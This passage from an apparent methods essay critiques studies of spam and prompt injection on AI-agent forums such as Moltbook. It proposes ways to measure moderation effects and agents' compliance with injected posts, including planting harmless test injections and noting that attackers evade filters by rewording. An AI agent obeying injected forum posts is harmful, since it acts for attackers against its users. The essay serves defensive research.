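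Their largest effect followed a limit on new agents' activity, introduced on 8 February. During their first 24 hours, agents could make at most three posts and 20 comments and create one community. The average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96.

The limit probably explains only part of the fall. The average new agent still made 3.57 posts, above the supposed maximum of three, so the site can't have applied the limit to everyone. Other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4 per agent, far below what the limit allowed. That could happen if a few accounts had previously made nearly all the comments, but the new agents had also changed. Their number nearly tripled, and token transactions, which rarely involve conversation, surged on 9 February, when the site published more than 371,000 posts despite the new limits.

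On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in its largest community, "general". Such posts fell by 83% there, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If those shares cover the full weeks, other posts fell by about 79%, from 35,300 to 7,500 a day.

Using the other posts as a control gives a much smaller effect. Without the rule, cryptocurrency posts would also have fallen by 79%, to about 5,100 a day, and the actual number was 18% lower. The share later fell to 15.1%, so the effect may have grown, but the share rebounded to 53.1% after another set of changes on 25 February.

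The changes on 25 February included puzzles that agents had to solve before their posts became public, and looser advice about following other agents. Posts rose by 160% and the share marked as spam nearly doubled. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded from this that verification had failed to reduce spam. But the share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so the number of verified posts rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

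If unverified posts stayed hidden from agents, the puzzles may have greatly reduced exposure even as attempts increased. But the researchers' crawler could collect unverified posts, so agents may have been able to read them too. It would help to know the spam rate among verified posts alone.

The date of the change is also uncertain. 10a Labs places the introduction of the agent test in early February, and more than half of posts already had verified status before the 25th. Verification may therefore already have been in place during the week before the change.

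About four days later, Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat file, and posts fell by 48%. The comparison period included the surge that followed the changes on 25 February, so some of the fall may have been the end of that surge. Afterwards, the site still had 17,616 posts a day, 45% more than in the week before the surge.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the six changes that hard limits work and soft guidance doesn't. But they attribute the 48% fall to a line of advice in the new heartbeat file, which is soft guidance because the site doesn't enforce it.

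### Better comparisons

A new comparison of platforms should use one definition and one detector, but measure the detector's errors separately on each platform. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, researchers would need coders to label about 4,700 random posts from each platform. At one minute per post, this would take each coder about 78 hours per platform. Labelling a larger share of flagged posts than of other posts, then weighting the results to correct for the difference, would reduce the work.

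Researchers should also compare platforms at the same age, because launches attract curious users and spammers. Where possible, they should use the same calendar weeks, because attackers' methods and agents' models change over time. Moltbook and Clawk could meet both conditions. A skill directory first recorded Clawk's skill on 1 February, four days after Moltbook opened, so their first two months would cover almost the same period.

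Comparing communities within one platform removes more differences. They share accounts, a heartbeat and a registration process, but a rule may apply in only one of them, as Moltbook's cryptocurrency rule did in the "general" community. Researchers could also compare posts by the same account in different communities, which would separate the effect of the community from the effect of who posts there. Most communities are too small for this, since the median one has two posts. Attackers also choose where to post, and may prefer "general" because it has the most readers.

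Researchers could test moderation directly by posting the same harmless injections on several forums, at random times and from accounts of the same age, and recording how long each stays up. This would measure how well each forum removes injections, regardless of how many attackers it has. *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon, 2013) used a similar approach to test how well hosting companies noticed compromised sites.

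### A difference-in-differences example

Difference in differences compares the change in the rate on a platform that introduces a rule with the change on one that doesn't. The change on the second platform is used to estimate how the rate on the first would have changed without the rule.

Suppose forums A and B each have 100,000 posts a week. Forum A starts blocking well-known attack phrases and suspending the accounts that use them, while forum B changes nothing. A researcher's detector finds these numbers of injections:

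| Forum | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the filter | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| B, without it | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |

A's injections fell by 500 and B's fell by 200, so the estimated effect of the filter is 300 fewer injections. If A had followed the same trend as B, it would have had 800 injections instead of 500, so the filter appears to have prevented 37.5% of the injections expected without it.

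This calculation is right only if the two forums would have changed by the same amount without the filter, if the filter didn't affect B, and if the detector worked equally well throughout. The same four counts could come from very different situations:

| What really happened | Injections prevented on A | Injections prevented on A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions were correct | 300 | 300 |
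| Attackers moved 100 injections from A to B | 200 | 100 |
| Attackers on A reworded their injections | 0 | 0 |

In the case where attackers moved, both forums would have had 700 injections without the filter. The filter stopped 100 on A, and attackers moved another 100 from A to B, leaving 500 on A and 800 on B. The difference of 300 between the forums counts the moved injections twice, once as a reduction on A and once as an increase on B, the control forum, so it is three times the overall reduction of 100.

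With rewording, suppose the detector finds 80% of injections at first and each forum has 1,250. The actual number then falls to 1,000 on each forum for reasons unrelated to the filter. The detector still finds 80% of them on B, or 800, but only half of the reworded ones on A, or 500. The estimate is the same even though the filter prevented no injections.

Researchers can check whether attackers moved from A to B by looking for A's attack templates, links and wallet addresses on B after the change. They can also add a control forum that attackers are unlikely to move to, perhaps because it uses another language. To check whether attackers reworded their posts, researchers should have people label random unflagged posts written on both forums before and after the change, then recalculate the detector's recall for each period.

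Several weeks of earlier data would show whether the forums had been following similar trends. They would also help show how unusual the result is, since 100,000 posts from one forum still represent only one rule change. Researchers could repeat the calculation as if the filter had begun in each of 20 earlier weeks. If none of those false dates produced an effect as large as the real one, the real result would rank first of 21, roughly equivalent to a 5% significance level. But a burst by one spammer could easily produce a larger effect in one of those weeks, and the real result would then not rank first.

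### Random assignment

An experiment on a private replica can avoid many of these problems. Zenity Labs ran a simple version, a private trial with a copied feed. A fuller study could give identical agents access to the same pool of posts and randomly assign each agent to see the newest posts, the most popular ones or a random selection. The software would record every post that entered an agent's input and every action that followed, so researchers could measure exposure and compliance separately.

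Detecting a small difference in compliance would take many trials. Distinguishing a compliance rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 47,000 independent exposures for each version of the platform. If each exposure cost five cents, as each email to Irrarázaval's agent did, testing two versions would cost about $4,700. The test would also need many different injections, because 47,000 exposures to one post could show only how agents respond to that post.

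If the agents can reply to each other, an agent that sees the popular feed may pass an injection to one that sees the newest posts. Researchers would then need several separate copies of the whole forum and should randomly assign a feed to each copy. The certainty of the result would depend mainly on the number of copies, not the number of agents.

A replica has no real attackers, so it can't show whether a registration fee or a posting limit would reduce attempts. The operator of a live platform could test either by applying it to a random half of new accounts. An attacker with many accounts might post from those in the other half, so the operator would need to put accounts that seem to have the same owner in the same half.
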